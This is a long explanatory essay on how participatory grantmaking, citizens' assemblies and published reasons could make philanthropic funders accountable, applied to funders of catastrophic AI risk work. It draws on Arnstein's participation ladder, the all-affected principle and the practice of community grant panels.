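# Participatory grantmaking, citizens' assemblies and published reasons as remedies for unaccountable philanthropy, and their use in AI risk funding

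## What it means for a funder to be unaccountable

Participatory grantmaking, citizens' assemblies and published reasons are ways of opening a charitable funder's decisions to people outside it. Advocates propose them because a private foundation can spend very large sums on public matters without answering to voters, customers or the people its grants affect.

A private foundation is a charity that usually gets its money from one person, family or company, holds it as an endowment and gives some of it away each year as grants. A charity that raises money from the public has to keep its donors willing to give, and a government department answers to ministers and voters. A foundation with a full endowment faces neither constraint. *Sharing Power?* (Husted, Finchum-Mason and Suárez, 2021) puts the assets of American foundations at nearly $1 trillion.

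### Who can correct a foundation

In the United States, the first check on a foundation is its own board. The trustees (or directors) owe legal duties of care and loyalty to the charity's purpose, and they can dismiss the chief executive or reject a strategy. But the founder often picks the first trustees and serves alongside them, and the board usually chooses their successors.

The Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax authority, enforces fairly mechanical rules. A private foundation must pay out roughly 5% of its investment assets each year. It may not do business with its insiders or back a candidate for office, and it may pay for lobbying only within narrow exceptions. It must file a public annual return listing its grants. Breaking these rules triggers penalty taxes, and in bad cases the foundation loses its tax exemption. State attorneys general, who represent the public's interest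 in charitable assets, can go to court to recover misspent money or remove a trustee. When the AI developer OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated over how much control its nonprofit parent would keep.

Neither authority judges whether a grant was wise. A foundation that puts $50 million into a foolish but charitable programme has broken no rule. The people best placed to call it foolish, such as rejected applicants, recipients who think the terms harmful and residents of the affected town, generally lack standing, the legal right to bring a case. Courts allow a few exceptions for people with a special interest in a particular charity. Other countries divide the work differently (England and Wales have a Charity Commission), but there too the regulator looks for misconduct and leaves the choice of grants to the trustees.

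### Reasons, questions and consequences

Accountability here means a duty to explain one's decisions to someone who can question them and impose a consequence. Giving reasons, being open to question and facing a consequence can each occur without the others. A decision-maker can give reasons without anyone else's involvement, but being open to question requires a second party who is owed an answer. Facing a consequence means losing the budget, the post or the right to make the next decision if the answer is bad. A minister who closes a hospital has to say why, has to take questions on it in parliament and may lose office over it.

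Suppose a foundation that funds coastal flood defences publishes a careful four-page account of why it is giving $20 million for a sea wall at one town. Residents of the next town along the coast read it, see that the wall will push the water towards them, and send the foundation their calculation. Nobody at the foundation has to reply. The wall is built, the trustees keep their seats, and next year's budget is the same size. The residents know why the foundation funded the wall, but they have no power over the decision or the people who made it.

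Calling a funder unaccountable also requires saying to whom. The foundation's staff in the example answer to the trustees and can lose their jobs, so all three parts of accountability are present within the foundation. But the foundation has no such duty to the people outside it.

The remedies respond to the complaint that private wealth sets public priorities. A donor who decides that malaria, schooling or AI is the most important problem of our time can hire researchers, found institutes and pay for advocacy without having to win majority support. Husted and colleagues write that foundations have the power to define both society's challenges and how society will go about solving them, while private foundations don't have to answer to a broad body of citizens or elected officials. The complaint is about who gets to choose, so someone can accept it and still think that a given donor chose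 well.

### What each remedy claims to supply

Participatory grantmaking gives funding decisions to the people the funder aims to serve. *Who gets to decide who decides?* (Abubakar 2026) uses a definition from the Participatory Grantmaking Community, a network of practitioners, that covers decisions about strategy and criteria as well as single grants. This distinction has roots in Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder" of citizen participation. The usual instrument is a community grant panel, a small group of affected people who review applications and choose or recommend the winners. At the Disability Rights Fund, for example, people with disabilities set the strategic direction and allocate the grants. Participatory grantmaking supplies the consequences that accountability requires, because a proposal that the affected people think is bad gets no money. But a panel with the final say replaces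 the funder more than it holds the funder to account, and somebody then has to check the panel. The funder also keeps the endowment and can decline to renew the panel's budget.

Husted and colleagues surveyed 148 of the largest US foundations between May 2020 and January 2021 and found that only around 10% let grantees or affected community members decide how to allocate grant money. About 83% had directly involved outsiders in some way over the previous two years, mostly by asking for their views or seating them on advisory bodies. Seven in ten of the foundations approached did not respond, and those that did may have been keener on participation, although weighting for non-response barely changed the results. About 88% of the foundations that involved outsiders said they did so because it makes grantmaking more effective, while shifting power to affected communities was among the reasons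 they gave least often. Most of them, then, wanted better information, which a funder can collect without becoming accountable to anyone.

Organisers of a citizens' assembly draw its members from the whole population by lottery, a method called sortition. They usually correct the draw so that the group matches the population on traits such as age, sex, region and education. The members hear evidence, question the people who give it, deliberate, and then decide or recommend. An assembly suits problems that affect everyone and so have no identifiable community of affected people. Its main claimed contribution is questioning by people who have no stake in the funder's good opinion and have enough time to follow up on first answers. Whether any consequence follows depends on the assembly's terms. The funder must follow binding decisions but can ignore advisory ones. A "comply or explain" rule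 is a middle option, under which the funder must either follow a recommendation or publish its reasons for not doing so.

Publishing reasons is the cheapest of the remedies, and it leaves all decision-making power with the funder. A grant rationale is a public statement of why a funder made a grant, what the grant should achieve and what might go wrong. It contains much more than a tax return, which gives only the recipient, the amount and a line on purpose. Advocates hope that publishing reasons will lead to fuller accountability, because outsiders can challenge reasoning they can read, and a funder that keeps losing public arguments will damage its reputation. That may happen, but the sea wall example shows that it need not. Funders also vary a good deal in what they disclose.

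### Who pays for work on catastrophic AI risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes or enables a vast disaster. For example, people might lose control of a very capable system, or someone might use one to design a pathogen. A few donors supply much of the philanthropic money for preventing such disasters, and the sums have grown very fast.

The biggest grantmaker with reducing AI risk as a central aim is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It directs other people's money, chiefly that of Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, of which other donors provided over $200 million. A later post, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, puts its funding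 for technical AI safety, security and building up the field at $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and, on current course, more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million of that in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Work on biological risks received more than $150 million in addition.

In a March 2026 letter, Coefficient Giving's chief executive warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. It then roughly tripled, and nobody outside the organisation except its donors had to agree. Individual decisions have also become faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. A $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute was approved 12 days after the first conversation. The organisation argues for speed because AI able to transform the world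 may be only a few years away. This is a serious argument, but 12 days is too short to hold a citizens' assembly and leaves little time to consult a panel.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is much smaller. It organises rounds in which invited evaluators recommend grants to donors, mainly the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists $2 million for the late 2019 round and about $42 million for the two rounds of 2023, including nearly $10 million through a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants. In 2025, twelve evaluators recommended $34.33 million in grants, with Tallinn making the final adjustments, according to *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an outside breakdown of the 89 organisations on the list, classifies 86% of the money as AI funding. SFF expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million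 across all its 2026 rounds. The upper figure is about a twenty-fifth of what Coefficient Giving is on course to commit to AI.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has more money behind it than either. At the end of 2025 it held $140.2 billion of OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion of rights to shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It is the largest charity in the United States by assets, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026), which relays reporting by the *New York Times*. It gave away about $41 million in 2025, or about 0.025% of those assets, but in the eight months before December 2026 it approved commitments of $1 billion and paid out several hundred million.

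Only part of the OpenAI Foundation's giving concerns catastrophe. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, a note from March 2026, board chair Bret Taylor promised at least $1 billion over the following year for disease research, jobs, "AI resilience" and community programmes. The community programmes began on the advice of a commission that OpenAI had consulted. A longer-term commitment of $25 billion covers disease and resilience together. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba, who heads the resilience programme, reported that more than $130 million of grants were close to completion, covering biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. The foundation's wealth consists of shares in a company that builds AI systems, so it has a stake in how seriously the world takes their dangers.

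Other funders work on a smaller scale than these three. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists one that started in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism and makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects. It also lists a training organisation that made its first grants in 2026.

### Why these funders look for neglected problems

Coefficient Giving describes its goal as progress on "the most important and neglected problems" in its field. The term "neglected" comes from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with limited means. In this sense, a problem is neglected when it gets little money or attention relative to the harm it threatens. For a disaster that may never happen, that harm is measured as expected harm, the size of the disaster multiplied by its probability. For example, a one-in-a-hundred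 chance of a billion deaths amounts to ten million expected deaths. A field can therefore receive a billion dollars a year and still count as neglected.

The case for seeking out such problems rests on diminishing returns. The first grants in a field go to the best people and the most obvious experiments, and later grants go to what is left. A common simplification is that total spending of *x* does *k* log *x* of good, where *k* stands for how important the problem is and how easy it is to make progress on it. The next dollar then does *k*/*x* of good. If two problems have the same *k*, but one gets $10 million a year and the other gets $1 billion, an extra dollar does a hundred times as much good for the first. Coefficient Giving calls its own version of this approach "marginalist", and tries to move money between its funds until the last dollar does about as much good in each.

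The formula overstates the value of the very first dollars. Coefficient Giving says that when it entered AI safety over a decade ago, it could not find enough capable people or a clear strategy to fund. Some problems also get no money because others looked at them and found nothing useful to do. Such a problem would have a small *k*, but a funder has to guess *k*.

Early money can achieve a lot when the funder guesses right. In 2019 Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a side project of some students who thought software engineers should have a summer programme to prepare them for AI safety careers. The first cohort had five fellows. The project became MATS, a research training programme that now takes several cohorts a year of around 100 people and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. A funder's favourite success is weak evidence about its average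 grant, but this one shows the sort of grant the strategy exists to make, which is small, odd and on a subject that very few philanthropists then took seriously. The OpenAI Foundation relies less on this reasoning. Zaremba explains its choice of areas by "large, near-term risks and immediate impact", and children's use of AI already gets public attention, though in cybersecurity the foundation plans to favour organisations that cannot afford their own defences.

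This makes the remedies awkward for a funder like Coefficient Giving, which aims to support what most people and institutions overlook. A panel or an assembly would give the choice of grants to people drawn from that same majority. The fear is that money would drift away from neglected catastrophic risks towards causes that are more familiar or already better funded. In 2019, for example, a student summer school on the dangers of future AI would probably have lost out to a hospice. But a funder that treats public indifference as the mark of a good opportunity also dismisses one of the few signs that it might be wrong. If it has misjudged the risk, two members of staff can act on the mistake within a fortnight, and no one outside has the standing to make them answer for it.

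## Choosing which decisions to open and who takes part

Before it recruits anyone, a funder that wants to involve outsiders in its decisions has to choose which ones to open and how much power over them to give up. "We involve the community" can describe anything from publishing a leaflet to transferring a whole budget.

### Stage and power

Grantmaking has roughly four stages. A funder picks a cause, such as malaria or AI risk, writes a strategy and criteria for judging applications, chooses the grants, and later reviews what they achieved. Each stage limits the next. A panel choosing among ten applications cannot fund an eleventh that the criteria excluded, which is why Abubakar stresses the stage at which community members join.

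In 1960s Denver, city planners noticed that shopkeepers in a poor district overcharged, and concluded that the residents needed consumer education. The residents pointed out that the same shopkeepers gave credit and advice, and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. So the planners and residents agreed to set up credit institutions instead. If the planners had asked only which organisation should run the classes, the residents could at best have picked a good provider for a programme they did not need.

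The Denver story comes from Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, which is still the usual starting point on how much power participants have. Arnstein had advised the US government on Model Cities, a federal programme that paid cities to plan the renewal of run-down districts. Her ladder ranks eight ways of involving people by how far they can determine the result:

1. Manipulation: officials put residents on committees to win their endorsement.
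2. Therapy: officials treat residents' complaints as something to cure in the residents.
3. Informing: officials tell people what will happen.
4. Consultation: officials ask for opinions and promise nothing.
5. Placation: a few hand-picked residents get seats, but others can outvote them.
6. Partnership: both sides negotiate, under ground rules that neither can change alone.
7. Delegated power: residents have the dominant say over a plan or programme.
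8. Citizen control: residents run the whole thing and can negotiate the terms on which outsiders may change it.

Arnstein called her ladder of participation a simplification and thought the real world might have 150 rungs. For a funder, four levels are enough: informing, consulting, co-deciding and delegating. Manipulation and therapy only imitate participation, and placation gives people seats on a committee but still only consults them. People's input is binding when a funder co-decides with them or delegates to them, and otherwise only advisory.

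Counting seats is a poor way to tell these levels apart. In Philadelphia the residents' organisation had five of the eleven seats on the Model Cities committee, so the other six members could have outvoted it together. Arnstein still classed the arrangement as a partnership, because no plan could go to the city council until the organisation had reviewed it and the two sides had settled their differences. The organisation also received more than $20,000 a month, which paid for its own planners and organisers. A grant panel that relies on the foundation's staff for every briefing may have less power than its voting rights suggest.

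Combining stage with power gives a grid. The one below places four processes on it, of which only the sea wall case is invented.

| | Informing | Consulting | Co-deciding | Delegating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cause** | | OpenAI's commission on its nonprofit | | |
| **Strategy and criteria** | | | | Hill Neighborhood Corporation, New Haven |
| **Choice of grants** | The sea wall foundation | | Disability Rights Fund | |
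| **Review of results** | | | | |

The sea wall foundation published its reasons but did not have to reply to anyone. OpenAI took advice from a commission, and the OpenAI Foundation's community programmes followed, but the company was free to ignore the advice. In New Haven, residents of the Hill district set up a corporation to write the city's entire Model Cities plan. The city gave the corporation $110,000 of its $117,000 planning grant, and the corporation held eleven of the twenty-one seats on the board that reviewed the plan.

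The Disability Rights Fund is harder to place. The Participatory Grantmaking Community defines participatory grantmaking as a funder ceding its decisions, which belongs in the right-hand column. *Deciding Together* (Gibson 2018), a guide for funders, uses almost the same definition and opens with the fund as its model case. Yet donors then held half the seats on the fund's grantmaking committee and activists with disabilities the other half, with an activist majority planned for 2019. So in practice, people in the field also apply the term to co-deciding.

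None of the four processes covers the review of results. This is unfortunate, because a review comes closest to full accountability: next year's budget can depend on how well the funder answers for last year's grants. A review also slows grantmaking the least. Coefficient Giving could still approve grants in 12 days while a group had the power to cut programmes that had done badly. A funder of neglected problems risks the most by opening the choice of cause, because participants could then send the money to a hospice, which they cannot do if they choose only among AI safety grants.

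### Power that the donor can take back

Suppose a foundation gives a panel of residents full control over $5 million a year. A critic can still deny that this makes the foundation accountable:

1. One party holds another to account only if it can impose a consequence that the other cannot simply cancel.
2. The foundation can close the panel, cut its budget or rewrite its mandate (the written limits on what it may decide) whenever it likes.
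3. So the foundation can cancel what the panel does to it, if not this year then at the next renewal.
4. The panel therefore does not hold the foundation to account. The residents have received power as a gift, and they have no right to more of it.

Requiring a consequence that nobody can cancel looks too strict. Parliaments can abolish the auditors who criticise them, but auditors are still useful because abolishing one would cause a scandal and perhaps lose the government votes. The usefulness of a delegated power therefore depends on how much taking it back would harm whoever granted it.

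A foundation usually loses little by keeping a final veto. Federal law also gave city councils in the Model Cities programme a final veto, and Arnstein concluded that no Model City had reached citizen control. But residents could still bargain. Philadelphia wanted federal money, and when a community spokesman threatened to organise a protest against its application, the city gave residents time to rewrite the section on participation, then sent their version to Washington word for word. Only about 15 of the first 75 cities shared significant power, and all but one of those did so only after angry demands from citizens. A foundation with a full endowment doesn't apply to anyone for money, so the same tactic has much less force against it.

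The objection is weaker than it seems. Once the panel has spent its $5 million, the foundation cannot get the money back, and the panel may have made grants that the foundation's staff would have refused. The residents have exercised real power over that sum, though they have none over the rest of the endowment or the decision to continue.

Donors have three obvious ways to answer the critic. The most complete is to put the money in trust beforehand, with independent trustees whom the trust deed obliges to pay out as the panel decides. The Austrian heiress Marlene Engelhorn used a trust account in this way for a citizens' assembly in 2024. The donor can't take back power over the money in the trust, but still writes the deed and chooses how much goes in. A billionaire who puts 1% of a fortune in trust is as unaccountable as before for the other 99%. The trust is also a new body with its own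 money, and somebody has to be able to question it too. In a field that changes as fast as AI, a mandate that made sense in 2024 may be useless by 2027, and nobody can then amend it.

A multi-year commitment is weaker but easier to correct. If the foundation promises $5 million a year for five years, the panel still has $20 million to come after its first round. By the fifth year it has no more money promised, and its members have the same reason to please the donor as any other grantee hoping for renewal. The foundation can avoid this by extending the commitment by a year every year, so that it can leave only after funding several more rounds. Either way, the promise has to be a contract with someone who can sue to enforce it, because a panel with no legal existence can't enforce a pledge made in a press release.

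Under a comply-or-explain rule, the foundation keeps all its decision-making power but must explain itself when it rejects the advice it asked for. British corporate governance uses the same approach, and shareholders who dislike a listed company's explanation can vote against the directors. A foundation has no shareholders, so people who dislike its explanation can only think less of it. The rule's force therefore depends on how much people mind when a foundation asks for advice and then overrules it.

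### What happens when a decision-maker ignores an assembly

Germann, Marien and Muradova measured this in *Scaling Up?* (2022) with an experiment in Ireland, where citizens' assemblies had already dealt with abortion and same-sex marriage. They recruited 1,309 adults online in the winter of 2020–21 and described a plan to pay every adult a basic income of €200 a week, which would replace most other benefits. Participants said whether they supported the plan, then read an invented account of how Ireland reached a decision, which always went against them. The researchers studied people who lost because those who get their way tend to accept almost any procedure.

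The researchers randomly assigned six versions of the accounts. In each version, either parliament or a referendum made the final decision. Before that, there was either no assembly, an assembly whose recommendation went against the participant's wishes and was adopted, or an assembly whose recommendation matched those wishes and was rejected. Participants then rated from 0 to 10 how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the result. The average effects were as follows.

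| Change in the process | Fairness | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly, advice followed | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| Assembly, advice overruled | +0.45 | +0.14 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Referendum instead of parliament | +1.49 | +1.17 |

When parliament decided without an assembly, the average fairness score was about 4.8. So following an assembly's advice raised the score by about a tenth of the scale, even though the assembly had recommended something participants opposed. Overruling the assembly removed half of the gain in fairness and most of the gain in acceptance, with no clear difference between politicians and voters overruling it. The benefits came from participants who distrusted politicians, while those with high trust rated the process much the same with or without an assembly.

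Because every participant had to lose, the assembly always disagreed with them when its advice was followed and agreed with them when it was overruled, which complicates the comparison. Some of the difference may reflect participants' frustration at losing even though the assembly had sided with them. Many participants also paid limited attention, and 40% could not correctly recall the final outcome, although the results were similar among those who remembered everything. A parallel Belgian experiment on transport policy, which Germann and colleagues discuss, also found that most of the benefit depended on following the advice, and that overruling both of two recommendations did more damage than overruling one.

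These results weaken the case for relying on comply or explain. On average, a decision-maker who consulted an assembly and overruled it fared no worse than one who had never consulted one. A funder in the same position would miss the benefit of following the assembly but face no penalty, which is a weak reason to comply. However, the experiment did not vary whether parliament explained its decision, and it covered only a single decision by a parliament. A foundation that overruled its assembly every year might fare worse. After France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, the government rejected 53% of the proposals and altered another 37%. In New Haven, according to Arnstein, a long history of "window-dressing participation" led residents to demand control, and they gained a good deal of it.

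### The all-affected principle

So far "the affected" has meant an easily identified group, such as people with disabilities or the residents of the Hill. The usual justification for giving such people a say is the all-affected principle, under which everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to the intuition that people without a say are subject to forces over which they have little or no control.

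Political theorists have mostly applied the principle to governments, but Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, note that many now extend it to companies and philanthropic organisations. They open with a novel in which a billionaire fires sulphur into the atmosphere from Texas to cool the planet. Some countries benefit, but others get worse storms and have no vote in Texas. A donor who funds work on a global danger also affects people who have no say in the decision, whether the work succeeds or backfires.

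Applying the principle requires deciding who counts as "affected". In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby (2020) ask whether a decision must actually, probably or only possibly affect someone's interests, and whether all interests count or only especially important ones. Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007) that if possible effects count, almost everyone should have a vote on almost every decision.

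Suppose a foundation can pay for a clinic in one of two towns, Ashby or Borley. If only people whom the decision actually affects may vote, Ashby's residents qualify if Ashby gets the clinic and Borley's qualify if Borley does, so nobody can know who may vote until the vote has been decided. The sensible fix is to include everyone whom any of the options would affect, which means both towns. But the foundation could have spent the same money in a third town or on another continent, so the people there should have a vote too. Goodin accepted the conclusion that, in principle, almost everybody on earth should have a vote on almost every decision.

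Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, thinks that Goodin reads the all-affected principle correctly, but that this reading defeats the principle's purpose. People wanted to use it to decide where to draw boundaries, and on Goodin's reading no boundaries are justified. Goodin replies that we should then look for the closest workable approximation, but that may not be the next-largest group. If a vote of all humanity is impractical, the same reasons may count against a vote of all Americans, and the principle offers no other way to choose.

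Goodin also holds that including too many people does no harm. If a decision affects a thousand people and a million others vote too, the million have nothing at stake, so their votes should be random and cancel out. Lagerspetz answers that people with nothing at stake still vote on prejudice or on mistaken ideas of their interests. Even a small bias of this kind is enough to change the result. If the million vote at random, the gap between the two sides is typically around a thousand votes, so a unanimous thousand would lose about one time in six. If 50.1% of the million vote against the thousand, their majority of 2,000 outvotes them. A funder of unpopular causes is more likely to face a slight public bias than random voting.

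For many foundations, Goodin's conclusion causes little difficulty in practice. A community foundation's deed may confine it to one county, whose residents are then roughly the people with something at stake. A funder that moves money between malaria, farm animals and AI according to where it does the most good has no such limit. Anyone who might have received the money could lose out from each grant. Who is affected therefore depends partly on which stage of the decision is opened. Choosing among applicants to a fixed programme directly affects a fairly small group, while choosing the cause affects anyone the money could have helped.

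Even the approximation fails for catastrophic AI risk. If advanced AI could kill everyone, everyone has an interest in work to prevent it, and no smaller group is the affected community. Some theorists would give people influence in proportion to their stakes. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* (2007), suggests measuring a person's stake as the largest difference in value to them between the possible outcomes. If one outcome is extinction, the stake is the rest of the person's life, which is larger for the young than the old but doesn't differ between a Californian and a Nigerian. Yet the funders' legal overseers are nearly all American, and an assembly drawn from the United States would leave out about 96% of the people at risk.

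### People not yet born

Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, and for many who work on catastrophic risk this is a large part of what makes it so bad. Future people cannot take part in anything today. Tännsjö uses this to argue against the principle that everyone affected by a decision should take part in it. Since political decisions affect future people, he argues, the principle is wrong, or at least utopian. He doesn't think including only the people who can take part solves the problem, because it may tilt the result towards them, and he writes that if we cannot include everyone, "it might be better to include none".

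Tännsjö avoids this problem by denying that we affect people in the distant future at all. Any large policy alters who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations different people will exist because of it. Someone born in 2300 into a world full of our nuclear waste would not have existed if we had stored the waste properly. If that person's life is worth living, our carelessness has not made them worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Tännsjö still thinks such carelessness can be wrong, but not because it damages anyone's interests.

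Extinction is an even clearer case, because afterwards there is nobody whose interests we could have damaged. On Tännsjö's account, the principle therefore doesn't entitle future generations to representation, however much their existence matters morally. Many people will take this as evidence that his idea of "affecting" someone is too narrow. His argument also doesn't exclude people alive today, billions of whom would be affected by a disaster in the next few decades.

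For moral decisions about the future, Tännsjö turns to a different argument for democracy, which depends on whether a group is likely to find the right answer, as in Condorcet's jury theorem. If 101 people judge a yes-or-no question independently and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If each has a 45% chance, the figure falls to about 16%. A funder who reasons this way would choose participants for how well they judge rather than because their interests are at stake, and on technical questions that favours dividing the work between citizens and experts.

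Fung and Gray describe a more modest use for the all-affected principle, as a warning that people with serious interests at stake have no influence. This use applies to AI risk funding, but it doesn't settle who should take part. A funder still has to choose between possible groups of participants, each of which leaves somebody out.

### Who could take the seats

**People with direct experience** are the natural choice for most participatory grantmaking. The Denver residents knew what the shopkeepers did for them better than the planners, who did not know. Diana Samarasan, who led the creation of the Disability Rights Fund, told Gibson that without activists the donors would have been making decisions "in the dark". Nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe, so the closest substitutes are people harmed by existing AI systems, survivors of other disasters, and staff who have watched safety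 decisions inside AI companies. Each group knows something useful, but people harmed by a biased hiring tool have no special knowledge of whether a future system could escape human control. A panel of them would probably favour the problems they know.

**Civil society delegates** speak for organisations that work on an issue. At the first United Nations dialogue on AI governance in July 2026, five coalitions agreed on common recommendations, which appear in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). Delegates come prepared and can follow a subject for years, and their organisations' members may be able to replace them. But they don't represent people who belong to no organisation. A federal review that Arnstein cites found that the residents involved in Model Cities were mostly upwardly mobile working-class people, whose agreement did not reliably show what unemployed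 or young people thought. Grantmaking adds a conflict of interest, since the organisations best able to send a delegate are often applying for the money.

**Stand-ins for future people** are present-day participants asked to argue for a later generation. In the Future Design experiments that the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and others began in Japan, some residents in a town planning exercise imagine living there decades from now and negotiate with neighbours who speak for the present. The exercise may well make people more patient. It is not representation in the ordinary sense because, as Tännsjö objects, the people represented can never hold their representatives responsible. Lagerspetz accepts such arrangements only as a possible way to improve the moral quality of decisions. They have a further weakness when the decision concerns catastrophic risk, because someone playing a resident of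 2060 assumes that people will be alive then, which is what the funder is trying to ensure. A better brief would ask the stand-in to argue from what humanity would lose if that later generation never existed.

**Members chosen by lottery** have the broadest claim to represent people with no special connection to the subject. They don't answer to an organisation and, unlike delegates, seldom want a grant. But the public didn't elect them and can't remove them for a bad decision, so they too are unaccountable to the population they resemble. A national lottery also excludes people in other countries.

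Organisers have tried to fix that last problem by holding the lottery across the whole world. An assembly on food and climate in early 2026 brought together 105 people from 60 countries, according to Democracy Without Borders, a group that campaigns for global democracy. According to *Climate and food from a global perspective*, an account on a German website about citizens' assemblies, an algorithm picked points on the map according to population, with slightly more from regions that climate change threatens, and local organisations looked for possible members near each point. The members then met online for 14 sessions of three hours. The extra weight for threatened regions is a small, practical example of giving people influence in proportion to their stakes. But each member stood for nearly 80 million people, and 42 hours is not long for a subject that most of them had never studied.

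People have proposed similar processes for AI since at least 2024, when Davies's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* set out options based on interviews and workshops held that summer. The main choice is between one global assembly and many linked local ones. A single assembly lets people from different countries argue with each other, but very few can attend. Linked events reach far more people but lose that exchange across borders. The "We, the Internet" project involved more than 5,500 citizens in 77 countries, according to Democracy Without Borders, though they discussed the internet mostly with people from their own country.

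The two can also feed into official meetings. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) proposes "docking points" at which UN dialogues and AI summits would have to consider the conclusions of assemblies around the world. On the grid, this is consulting, and the decisions belong to governments. A private funder could do the same at the cause or strategy stage by agreeing in advance to respond to an assembly's conclusions.

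The proposal calls for philanthropists to fund both local assemblies and the institutions to connect them. Connected by Data, which campaigns for a public voice in decisions about data and AI, helped write a fundraising plan for a Global Citizens' Assembly on AI, according to its *Annual Report 2025–26*. If an AI risk funder paid for such an assembly and then submitted its own strategy to it, the assembly would be judging the funder it depended on for its next round. Several funders could reduce that dependence by paying into a common trust before the lottery took place, provided that none could withdraw after reading the conclusions.

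## Running a community grant panel

Most community grant panels follow much the same steps in each grant round. The funder writes a mandate, recruits and trains members, and screens out ineligible applications. The members score or vote on the rest, deal with conflicts of interest, and decide which to fund. Later, someone reports on what the money achieved. Much of the practical knowledge comes from small funds tied to a movement or a place. Gibson's guide draws on 31 interviews, mostly with people who run such funds or sit on their panels, so it is a better source on how panels operate than on whether they are effective.

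### Writing the mandate

The mandate has to settle who can overturn the panel's choices. At UHAI EASHRI, an East African fund run by and for sex workers and LGBTI people, a committee of 13 activists chooses the yearly grants. The fund's board can ask questions about their choices but cannot change them. The Headwaters Foundation for Justice in Minnesota tells its panellists at the outset that its board must approve every dollar. When Gibson wrote, the board had not turned down a recommendation in 30 years.

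A veto suits trustees who remain legally responsible for the money, and Headwaters' staff find that panellists are happy to advise as long as they know that is their role. The worst arrangement is probably an undisclosed veto, because panellists learn of it only when someone uses it.

Funds differ on who writes the panel's criteria. Global Greengrants Fund, which makes about 800 environmental grants a year of $500 to $15,000, lets regional boards of activists write them, while its head office sets only general rules, such as the maximum grant. Other funds fix the criteria themselves and tell panel members this before they join. Fixed criteria make rounds comparable and are easier to defend to a rejected applicant, but they can exclude things that staff did not think of. Camden Giving, a charity that funds local groups in one London borough, ran quick grant rounds during the Covid lockdowns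 and expected its panels to favour urgent basic relief. The panels did fund relief, but a third of the 75 grants went to work that included arts and culture, such as a lunch delivered to the door with a virtual theatre performance.

Panel members sometimes prefer to leave part of the decision to staff. The Liberty Hill Foundation in Los Angeles began with a panel that made the final decisions, but its members found arguing over budget lines gruelling and eventually asked the staff to take over that stage.

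### Recruiting, paying and training members

To choose panel members, UHAI puts out an open call in which its partner organisations can nominate themselves or others. Staff draw up a shortlist and the board approves it. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, tried elections with thousands of voters, but most of the winners were men from Western Europe, so it now appoints some members as well. At Global Greengrants, existing advisers recommend new ones. Recommendations are a quick way to find people who know the field, but those people tend to know the same part of it. A lottery would avoid that problem, but a small panel chosen this way might include nobody who knows the applicants. Few panels use one.

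Large foundations that involve outsiders mostly turn to people they know. Husted and colleagues found that staff at these foundations chose the participants more often than anyone else did. About 53% of the foundations drew on their own networks, and 70% said an existing relationship was an important quality in a participant.

Funds disagree about whether donors should sit on the panel. Some panellists told Gibson that a donor's presence makes grantees hold back or show off. The founders of FundAction, a European fund for activists, argued over this and settled on a coordinating group of seven activists and one non-voting donor representative. The Disability Rights Fund gives its donors votes partly so that activists can learn how donors think.

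Only about a quarter of the foundations that involved outsiders paid them for their time, and 6% provided childcare. UHAI's members are volunteers, though it covers their costs and adds a small stipend. The Disability Rights Fund pays for members' personal assistants and sign language interpreters, according to *Participatory Grantmaking*, an evidence review for an Australian foundation (Ang, Abdo and colleagues, 2023). Translating grant applications can cost from $600 to $12,000.

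The argument for paying panellists is that people who can afford to work for nothing poorly represent the people a fund serves. One panellist at the New York Women's Foundation acknowledged being lucky to have an employer's support. But a panellist who needs the fee has a reason to please the funder. Agreeing beforehand on a flat fee for a fixed term removes most of that pressure.

Training usually covers the criteria, the scoring forms and how to read a budget. New members at UHAI also hear from experienced ones. If staff teach panellists to read applications exactly as staff do, the panel adds little. Jasmine McGinnis Johnson's 2013 study, discussed in *Participatory Grantmaking* (Wojcik, Ford and colleagues, 2020), compared the choices of community boards with those of conventional foundation boards. Both favoured older and more financially efficient organisations, and the only significant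 difference was that the community boards more often chose slightly smaller ones. Training may have nothing to do with this, because people who cannot see how good an organisation is tend to judge it by its age and size, whether or not they work for a foundation.

### Screening and scoring applications

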